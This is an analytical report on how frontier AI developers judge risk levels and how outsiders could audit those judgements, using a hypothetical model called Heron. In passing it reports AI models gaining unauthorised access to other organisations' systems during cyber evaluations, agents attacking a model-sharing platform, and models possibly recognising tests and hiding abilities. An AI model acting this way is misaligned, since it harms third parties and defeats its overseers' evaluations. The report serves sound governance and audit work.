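# Auditing how AI developers decide risk levels

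## How a developer arrives at a risk level

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds some of the most capable AI models. Before putting a new model to use, the company has to judge how much severe harm the model could cause, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-protected computer systems, or work against the people who run it. The company mostly makes this judgement alone, whereas a public agency makes the comparable judgement for a new medicine. The company's own staff choose which dangers to look for, design the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to go ahead. Auditing a risk level means examining these decisions as well as the model.

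Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The rules for acting on the results are in the company's safety framework, its published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Most frameworks centre on a rule that requires stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were already in place.

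Developers set out their reasoning in risk reports and safety cases. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, for how much risk its models pose. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the part on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment. A safety case is stricter, at least in principle. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can rest on the model's inability to do the harm, on controls that would stop it, or on evidence that the model is unlikely to try. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star", which suggests that the method is unfinished for AI.

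### Where safety frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025, and the count was the same in the version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* online in June 2026. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

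The number of policies has hardly changed, but developers have rewritten them. Anthropic alone has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is now in force. Before the February rewrite, which made the biggest changes, the policy committed the company to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since then Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that five large developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. These frameworks sometimes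 lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

Frameworks also differ in how strictly they bind a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and a young field will do badly against standards that took other industries decades to build. But the paper's main criticism matters for the rest of this report, because phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the important decisions to the company's discretion.

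### From a danger to a test score

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers can show where that discretion enters. The developer of a model called Heron has a framework much like the real ones, and two of its teams, A and B, work through the chain separately. Both teams are competent and want the right answer.

The chain starts with a list of dangers. Biological weapons are an obvious entry, so A and B both include them, but real companies differ over other dangers. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has rows for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the level it calls Critical. A danger missing from the list gets no threshold and perhaps no test.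 Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody had yet named.

The developer next builds a threat model, an account of who the attacker is and how the harm would come about. A lone biology graduate trying to reproduce a known weapon needs patient troubleshooting, while a well-funded group trying to design a new one needs expertise that only a few specialists have. Anthropic treats these as two dangers with separate thresholds, and a model can cross one without crossing the other. A and B both choose the lone graduate. But A imagines someone who uses Heron for a few days and then gives up or gets stuck, while B imagines someone who comes back to it every evening for months, and this will make a large difference later.

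The teams then need a threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold covers systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the damage could be catastrophic. Heron's developer has adopted the same sentence. It doesn't define how much help is significant, so A and B have to choose tests and set a cutoff on them.

Developers can choose from several kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists three in its biology part (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model and its test results). In automated evaluations, the model answers fixed questions. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure knowledge more than usefulness. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model and then judge what they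 got. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It costs the most, but it comes closest to measuring how much the model would help someone do harm.

For Heron, the teams choose a set of 200 questions about why laboratory procedures fail, plus a small uplift trial. Working virologists average 60% on the questions. A sets its threshold at that score, reasoning that a model weaker than an expert gives a novice less help than an expert would. B sets its threshold at 50% to leave a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues argue for such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

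Running the test requires judgement. Team A asks Heron each question once, in plain words, and counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which gives a score of 52%. Team B uses a version of Heron without the training that makes it refuse, gives it search tools, asks each question ten times and keeps the most common answer. That version scores 63%. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can change a score by more than the difference between the two teams' thresholds.

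Two scores and two lines give four possible comparisons, and Heron falls below the threshold in only one of them, A's score against A's line. The scores are also subject to chance. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so B's 63% could reflect a true score slightly under 60%.

### From a test score to a release

People who agree on a score can still disagree about what it means. In the uplift trial, thirty novices spent two days writing a plan for a harmless stand-in task, and those with Heron completed 1.3 times as much of it as those with only a search engine. A takes this at face value as a modest effect. B doubts that a two-day trial with thirty people shows much about months of determined use, and estimates that the real factor is closer to 3.

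Developers' actual verdicts can be close calls. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but described this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor, Mythos 5.1, in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, again with some uncertainty.

Teams within a company can also disagree about which evidence counts. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company can "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 9, Anthropic stated in a system card that it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing to investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future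 models. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but a team that looked only at the current model would have reached the opposite conclusion from a team that looked at the trend.

Suppose A concedes on the score, and Heron's developer treats the biology threshold as crossed. The framework then requires safeguards, so the engineers add a filter, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Hired testers get past it in one attempt out of ten. A concludes that the filter removes 90% of the added danger. B points out that an attacker can try again, and estimates that it removes 50%.

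Both estimates assume that the filter is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report that the company's blocking filters had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models for about eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic revised its February verdict on biological risk as a result. That verdict would have rested on a false assumption even if the tests of the filter had been perfect.

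What is left after safeguards is the remaining risk. Developers usually express it in words, but a rough calculation shows how the earlier choices pile up. Say that twenty people a year seriously attempt an attack, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success without Heron. That makes 0.02 expected attacks a year. If Heron multiplies an attacker's chance by *u*, and safeguards remove a share *s* of the increase, then

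added risk per year = 0.02 × (*u* − 1) × (1 − *s*)

With A's figures (*u* = 1.3, *s* = 0.9), the added risk is 0.0006, or about one expected attack in 1,700 years. With B's (*u* = 3, *s* = 0.5), it is 0.02, or one in 50 years. The estimates differ by a factor of 33, although neither team made an arithmetic mistake and both agree on the danger, the type of attacker, the number of attempts and, by now, the test score.

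The company must then decide what risk level the number represents. Whether one attack in 1,700 years is "low" depends on the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Frameworks are vaguest on this point, and all twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored under 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A writes "very low" and B writes "moderate". Outside experts can also question a label. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low", its reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

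The last step is deciding what to do with the model, and that decision need not depend on the risk level alone. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Heron goes on general sale if A's reading is accepted, but if B's is, it goes to a few vetted laboratories or its release is delayed.

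A third person might argue that rival models already give attackers the same help, so releasing Heron adds almost no risk. Developers call the risk that a release adds its marginal risk. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this argument needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The argument may well be correct for any single release, but if every company uses it, standards can fall everywhere without anyone having decided to lower them. Stelling and colleagues also raise this danger.

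Heron's maker could also keep the model for its own staff. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use the model. It calls for its own judgement, because the model may have access to code, training systems and security tools that customers never use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Anthropic's published risk reports cover an unreleased model only if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

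People outside the company would see a label, some test results and whatever reasoning the company chose to publish, but little of the argument between A and B. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) observes that the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than everyone else, including the company's own board and senior managers. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. California has taken a step in that direction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

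Verification needs a standard, however. An auditor could check whether Heron's maker followed its own framework, or whether that framework is any good, and A's "very low" might pass the first check and fail the second. The open questions are who should check judgements like these and against what standard.

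## Auditing the model, the process or the whole company

An auditor could check the risk label on Heron, a hypothetical model, by testing the model or by reading the two teams' papers to find out why one wrote "very low" and the other "moderate". A more ambitious auditor could examine everything Heron's developer runs, including models unknown outside the company.

Testing Heron would be an output audit, which examines a model's behaviour or abilities by testing the model itself. The finding is about the model, for example that Heron gets 63% of the laboratory questions right when it has search tools. Reading the papers would be a process audit, which examines how a developer reached and acted on its judgement of risk. The finding is about the developer, for example that Team A had no good reason to put the threshold at 60% instead of 50%. A developer that assessed a danger well and then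 ignored its assessment would also fail a process audit. A company audit covers all of a developer's models, equipment and practices, and its finding is about the risk from the company as a whole.

Both process audits and company audits have been done. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is close to a pure process audit because it was based only on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies rather than single models.

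*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into governance, model and application audits. Governance auditors examine the developer's management, including who is responsible for what and whether staff kept a dated record of design choices and tests. Model auditors test the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, checking properties such as its robustness to unexpected prompts and how easily someone could extract its training data. Application auditors monitor the products that other companies build on the model. A governance audit is a process audit, and the other two are mostly output audits. The scheme deals mainly with harms such as discrimination and privacy leaks, so its governance audits cover matters such as licensing terms, which may have little to do with a catastrophic risk level.

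The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, instead sorts outside assessments by purpose. Assessors doing confirmation examine how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Assessors doing robustness work test the developer's safety claims by methods of their own. (The Forum also lists supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff, but that is help more than a check.)

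Auditors can confirm a developer's conclusion by re-running its tests, reviewing whether the tests measure the right thing, or checking whether the results support the conclusion. Each method can miss problems. An auditor who reviews only a test's design will miss mistakes made in running it, and one who reviews only the argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they actually work.

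An audit can involve the model and still be about the process, as when auditors re-run a developer's tests. If they put Team A's 200 questions to Heron using Team A's method and get 52% again, they learn that Team A reported its result accurately. They still know little about how dangerous Heron is, because Team A's method did not bring out the model's full ability. To learn more about Heron's danger, they would have to choose their own questions and tools.

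### How a correct audit can mislead

An audit can be right about what it covered and still give people the wrong idea of a company's risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from judging the whole by only a part or a simplified picture of it. They describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and readers take it as typical. Developers also have research versions, partner previews, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Heron might pass every test while hundreds of employees can access the version without refusals that Team B used for its evaluation.

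Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same and its surroundings change. A model's behavior in practice depends on its standing instructions, filters, tools and sources of information. Suppose auditors test Heron's filter in March and find it blocks nine in ten dangerous requests. In April the engineers loosen the filter because chemistry teachers have been complaining. The March finding is now out of date, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

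Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do the work when a program splits it into many innocent-looking steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that fit this pattern fairly well, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests and reasonable if the test is isolated from the internet. However, a misconfiguration had connected these tests to the internet. An auditor who looked only at the decision to leave the safeguards off might have found nothing wrong with it.

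The remaining error is a mismatch between security boundaries. Heron's customers may face logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the company stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) with little protection. A thief who copies the weights can run Heron without any filter. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have lost research secrets to theft, and suspect there are more.

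Their remedy is to make the company the main unit of analysis and to examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. They include hardware partly because computing power that a company can't account for may point to a training run or internal deployment that nobody mentioned to the auditors. They include governance partly because auditors can better judge how far to trust a document if they know who wrote it and under what incentives.

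*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument about regulation. Legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, even though they were plainly at the frontier. If models start to learn continuously, it may also be unclear what counts as one model, while a company is easier to identify.

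Auditing a whole company takes a lot of time and staff. Brundage and colleagues concede that a company-wide view is "hard to achieve in practice", and an auditor with six weeks and a small team will have to pick something narrower. The way the company judges risk is a good candidate, because the same people and habits will produce its next judgement.

### Rules on management and rules on results

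Regulators had to choose between checking results and checking management long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work they apply to. A technology-based rule applies when the company acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to the output, and sets a result that the company must achieve or avoid. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage, and requires the company to look for hazards, choose its own controls, and monitor whether those controls work.

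Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, and keep records that inspectors could review. Chemical plants came under a similar rule in 1992, after the accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people. The plants must analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

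Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules make most sense when regulators can't easily measure results and when companies differ a lot or change quickly. If results are easy to measure, a performance rule will usually work better.

Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, and Heron illustrates how bad the measurement problem is. With Heron on sale, Team A expects 0.0206 attacks a year in total and Team B expects 0.04. The chance of five years without an attack is then about 90% if Team A is right and 82% if Team B is right. A regulator who waited five years would therefore learn almost nothing about which team was right.

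Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based rules for AI because uniform tests are a poor fit for a technology with so many uses. They make an exception for narrow products. AI-assisted car brakes, for example, can reasonably be tested like any other brakes. Safety frameworks as a whole are closer to management-based regulation, even though their capability thresholds resemble performance rules like the brake test, because the developer picks the threshold, the test and the consequences.

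Management-based regulation can fail because a company can write a plan it doesn't intend to carry out. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of this kind of regulation as potential, since they depend on whether regulators can get companies to take public goals seriously and carry out their plans.

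### The argument for process audits

The argument for auditing the process, and not only the model, has four premises:

1. Tests cover only a sample of what a model might do.
2. The same test results can support different risk levels.
3. The judgement that settles on one level leaves records that outsiders can check.
4. Checking improves the judgement.

Even extensive testing can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with Heron and never get a dangerous answer. With *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be 300 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company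 believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

One response to weak tests is to design better ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and it recommends designs that suit current models. Better tests are worth having, and for some dangers they may be the best use of an auditor's time. But someone must still decide when the tests are good enough, and that decision is part of the process.

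METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how the same results can support different risk levels. The reviewers had a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

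If competent people read the same results differently, the auditor's reading is to some extent just one more opinion. No auditor can prove that Heron triples an attacker's chances instead of raising them by 30%. But an auditor can work out where the disagreement comes from. Estimates of how much Heron helps an attacker differ by a factor of almost 7, and estimates of how well its filter works differ by a factor of 5, so the auditor knows to question those two assumptions. An auditor can also find mistakes that anyone would recognize as mistakes. For example, METR found that Anthropic, in its February report, had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one.

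The records that Brundage and colleagues list are test logs, release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers. They also propose that auditors interview staff about how decisions happen in practice. But the company writes most of this material itself. Staff can draft a tidy justification after the decision, and they may write less down once they know that outsiders will read it.

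I'd call this a strong objection to audits that rely on documents alone.

Auditors can do better by comparing different kinds of records. A company can easily polish a memo, but it would struggle to fake the raw logs of thousands of test runs, and staff may contradict the memo in interviews. Auditors can also report missing records as a finding. These checks may still miss deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues expect the less demanding levels of audit to catch honest errors more readily than fraud.

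There is less evidence that checking improves judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff trained the model towards dangerous abilities to see how far a malicious user could get, and outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method. OpenAI changed the training process in response and explained why it rejected some recommendations.

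Anthropic discovered a problem just by preparing for an outside check. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which led them to the fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

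Both stories come from the companies themselves, which have less reason to publicise a review that changed nothing, so the two cases show that checking can help but not how often it does. Regular audits might also lead to box-ticking, where companies improve their paperwork more than their judgement. This premise is the weakest of the four. Even if it turned out to be mostly false, process audits could still be worth having, because outsiders would learn how much to trust a company's label.

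### Testing models directly, or relying on liability

Testing models directly has practical advantages. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says the main advantage of model reviews is that they assess the source of the risk directly. Good documentation doesn't reduce a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can also test a public model without access to the developer's internal records. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

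METR's review of the February report also supports the case for direct testing. On the evidence Anthropic presented, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. METR could tell from reading the argument that it was weak, partly because the survey behind it had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including experience of the model's use and results from METR's own evaluations.

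Direct testing also has limits. OpenAI asked for a review of its methods on gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major developers could have run the experiments. Testers also need a company's permission to access a model that it uses only internally. They must then turn their results into a risk level, which puts them in the same position as Teams A and B. Mökander and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine both the technology and the organisation, and neither kind of audit seems able to replace the other.

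Liability is a more radical alternative. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, and it knows more about its models than any auditor will. It can choose its own precautions without an outsider questioning every test, and society doesn't pay for audits of companies that were already careful.

Liability works best when the harm is modest and easy to trace. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak an incentive, especially for problems such as pollution. It could work even less well for an AI catastrophe, because the damage might exceed everything the developer owns, victims might be unable to show which model the attacker used, and compensation couldn't help those who had died. A negligence case also requires examining the company's process, since the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Brundage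 and colleagues argue that audits can document such care in advance, so that the parties don't have to reconstruct it after the harm.

### A careful mistake and a lucky guess

Suppose Heron's developer does everything Team B would want. It tests a version without refusals, leaves a wide safety margin, invites criticism and concludes that Heron gives a novice little help. A year later a student finds a new way to prompt Heron, and the model turns out to be far over the threshold.

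A process auditor who had approved the assessment would not have been wrong, provided that the developer had no good reason to look for that kind of prompt. But the danger is the same however careful everyone was, so an auditor who has established only that the developer had good grounds for its conclusion should report just that, without claiming that the risk is low. The audit also covers how the developer acts on its judgement, so a developer that left Heron on sale after the student's discovery would still fail. If careful assessments kept underestimating the risk, that would be evidence of a bad method.

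Suppose a developer runs Team A's questions once, never tests its filter and releases Heron. Nothing bad happens, because Heron is too weak to help anyone. An output auditor would pass the model and a process auditor would fail the developer, and both would be right. The process failure matters because the developer will probably treat its next model the same way, and that model may be stronger.

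Luck can also make a company's safety record look better than it should. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, discusses an attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has had no incident as severe, which Benton considers "partly a matter of luck". This is the opinion of one former employee who is about to join METR, but counting incidents could not disprove it. An auditor who wanted to know whether Anthropic had been more careful than OpenAI would have to compare the precautions each company took.

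## Keeping one's own rules and having good rules

An auditor needs a standard for judging whether a developer took enough precautions, and the developer has usually published one in its safety framework. In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised in the framework. In an adequacy review, the auditor checks whether the framework and the way the developer applies it are good enough to keep risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues, who draw this distinction, prefer "review" to "audit" because an audit usually involves a legal duty, a more formal procedure and a higher level of assurance.

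A developer can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review, or the reverse. Suppose Heron's developer promises to test every new model on its 200 laboratory questions and to add safeguards if the model gets 95% of them right. Heron scores 63%, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards and keeps perfect records. A compliance reviewer would pass the company. An adequacy reviewer would point out that working virologists average 60%, so a model could far outdo the experts before the developer had to add safeguards. Suppose a more cautious rival sets its threshold at 50% and promises to repeat its tests every three months, but finishes one round three days late. The rival has broken its own rule, but the delay probably made nobody less safe.

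Similarly, a reviewer with a checklist could have confirmed that Anthropic had published its February risk report, as its policy requires. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research twice, once as first received and once allowing for changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the argument fell short even with the changes. Among other problems, the reviewers objected to how Anthropic had framed a staff survey, and noted from their own earlier research that people's answers to such questions tend to be poorly calibrated.

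Anthropic treats the two kinds of review separately. About once a year it will commission a third party to check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its external review of risk reports is closer to an adequacy review, because the reviewers comment on the strength of the reasoning and say where they disagree. This external review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge. GovAI calls that threshold a very high bar. The Trust had not asked for a review as of August, according to The Next Web, but METR has since reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

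### What a compliance reviewer can look at

Suppose Heron's developer has promised that a filter will screen every conversation for dangerous biology. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds, and the reviewer would learn something different about the filter from each.

Structural information describes how the company intends to govern itself. It includes public statements, organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers. A reviewer would learn that Heron's developer has a head of safeguards and that the board has discussed the filter. This information is easy to provide and exposes few secrets, but it is weak evidence that the filter works.

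Procedural information covers how the company puts its intentions into practice. It comes from process documents, internal reports, approval emails and interviews with the people in charge of each process. The reviewer might find the approval ticket for the filter and the procedure for changing the filter.

Reviewers get operational information by watching the work and talking to the people who do it. They might sit in on meetings, read message threads, or follow one task from start to finish. An engineer might mention over lunch that some conversations bypass the filter, which nobody had written down.

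Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them. It includes logs, monitoring tools, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests. Here the reviewer could send Heron a dangerous request and see whether the filter blocks it.

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters suggests how much the choice of evidence matters. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking for contractors' conversations. A reviewer reading documents would probably have found an accurate description of the filter and missed the gap. The filter's records would not have helped either, because the same setting switched off logging. To catch the problem, a reviewer would probably have needed to test the filter from a contractor's account, or to ask for a list of every route to the model and check each one.

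More revealing evidence is also riskier to share. Homewood and colleagues rate most technical sources as highly confidential, and cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies caused by third parties between 2000 and 2020. Staff may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. But employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers.

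### From a promise to a test

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as keeping a commitment. The easiest option is to grade the company on each commitment as written, either pass/fail or on a scale that allows for partial compliance. Outsiders can follow the results because each grade corresponds to a published sentence. But if the sentence is vague, two reviewers can grade the same conduct differently.

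Another option is to turn the commitments into controls. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk, and a reviewer can check whether the company has it in place. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example whose objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The company names two people to monitor the safety case, keeps a procedure for escalating incidents, sorts user feedback, reviews its threat model every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and records any deviations. Financial auditors already work this way. This approach costs more, and the company may find a rigid list of controls hard to adapt when a new danger appears.

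The remaining option is to score processes for maturity, usually on five levels. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds, a company at level one does little or no forecasting. At level three, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. At level five, its forecasts match those of the best human forecasters, and reviewers can recalculate the accuracy figures. A maturity score can capture differences that a yes-or-no control misses, such as whether the meeting after each release lasts two hours or five minutes. Homewood and colleagues think maturity scoring probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels of quality but compliance needs only one.

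Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. That wording requires nothing, so a company can't break it. In the current version, Anthropic "will usually" seek outside feedback on a draft risk report. This is firmer, but a reviewer still couldn't say whether a company that didn't seek feedback on one report in three had kept its word.

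Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation. For Heron's developer, a full control might look like this:

- Trigger: a biology score comes within seven points of the threshold, which is roughly the margin of error on 200 questions.
- Owner: the head of risk assessment, who has no part in planning the launch.
- Record: the dated request to the experts, a list of what they received, their written advice, and the company's reply to each recommendation, all on file before the release decision.
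- Test: the reviewer takes every release decision since the last review, identifies those that met the trigger, and looks for the record. One missing or late record is a fail.

The reviewer should get the list of decisions from the release logs rather than from the owner, who would leave out any decision they had forgotten.

This control would have failed in Heron's case. Team A's score was 52%, eight points below the 60% threshold, so the developer could have released Heron without consulting anyone and still passed its compliance review, even though Team B's score was 63%. The developer could add a second trigger for cases where two internal assessments fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That would catch Heron, but it would also give managers a reason not to set up a second team.

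Neither version of the control covers whether the experts knew the subject or whether the company was right to reject their advice. A pass means little until someone has judged whether the control serves its purpose, which is itself a small adequacy review.

### How thorough a review to ask for

Homewood and colleagues combine these and a few other choices into three versions of a compliance review. The "Big Four" in the table are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

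| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Public statement that a review took place | Overall result in public, summary for key outsiders | Summary in public, detailed results for key outsiders |
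| Response to failings | No delay to any plans | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company can mix the columns, but some combinations make little sense. For instance, a reviewer who sees only charts and minutes can't test detailed controls and doesn't need a model specialist to read those documents.

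The minimalist version might be a reasonable practice run, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. The company could pick a convenient month, show the reviewer its tidiest documents, announce that it had been reviewed and change nothing. The more ambitious version would start to give a reviewer a fair chance of finding a real breach. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either version for a first review.

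One weakness of a yearly review is that staff may behave better when they know reviewers are coming. If the company tied the review to a model's release, staff would at least behave better when it mattered most, but companies would probably resist delaying the release. Frameworks also change quickly, so a yearly reviewer at Anthropic would have to work out which version of the policy applied on which date.

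### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Stelling and colleagues assessed how good twelve companies' frameworks were, whereas a compliance reviewer takes the framework as given. They divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion had a checklist, and each company got one of seven scores for each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked all 780 scores. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance.

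The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' practices on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, such a company would score 75%, against a median of 20%, which suggests that good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. On risk analysis, it would score only 39%, so the industry may still lack methods worth copying in that area.

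Besides missing risk tolerances and not searching for unknown dangers, almost all the frameworks shared several other gaps. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's restrictions). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

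For these scores, Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, but could not tell whether the company had designed it well. Heron's 95% threshold would score well on a criterion that rewards numerical thresholds, even though it would protect nobody. A company with strong internal practices but a thin document would score badly. The study is only half an adequacy review in that it covers the frameworks but not how companies apply them.

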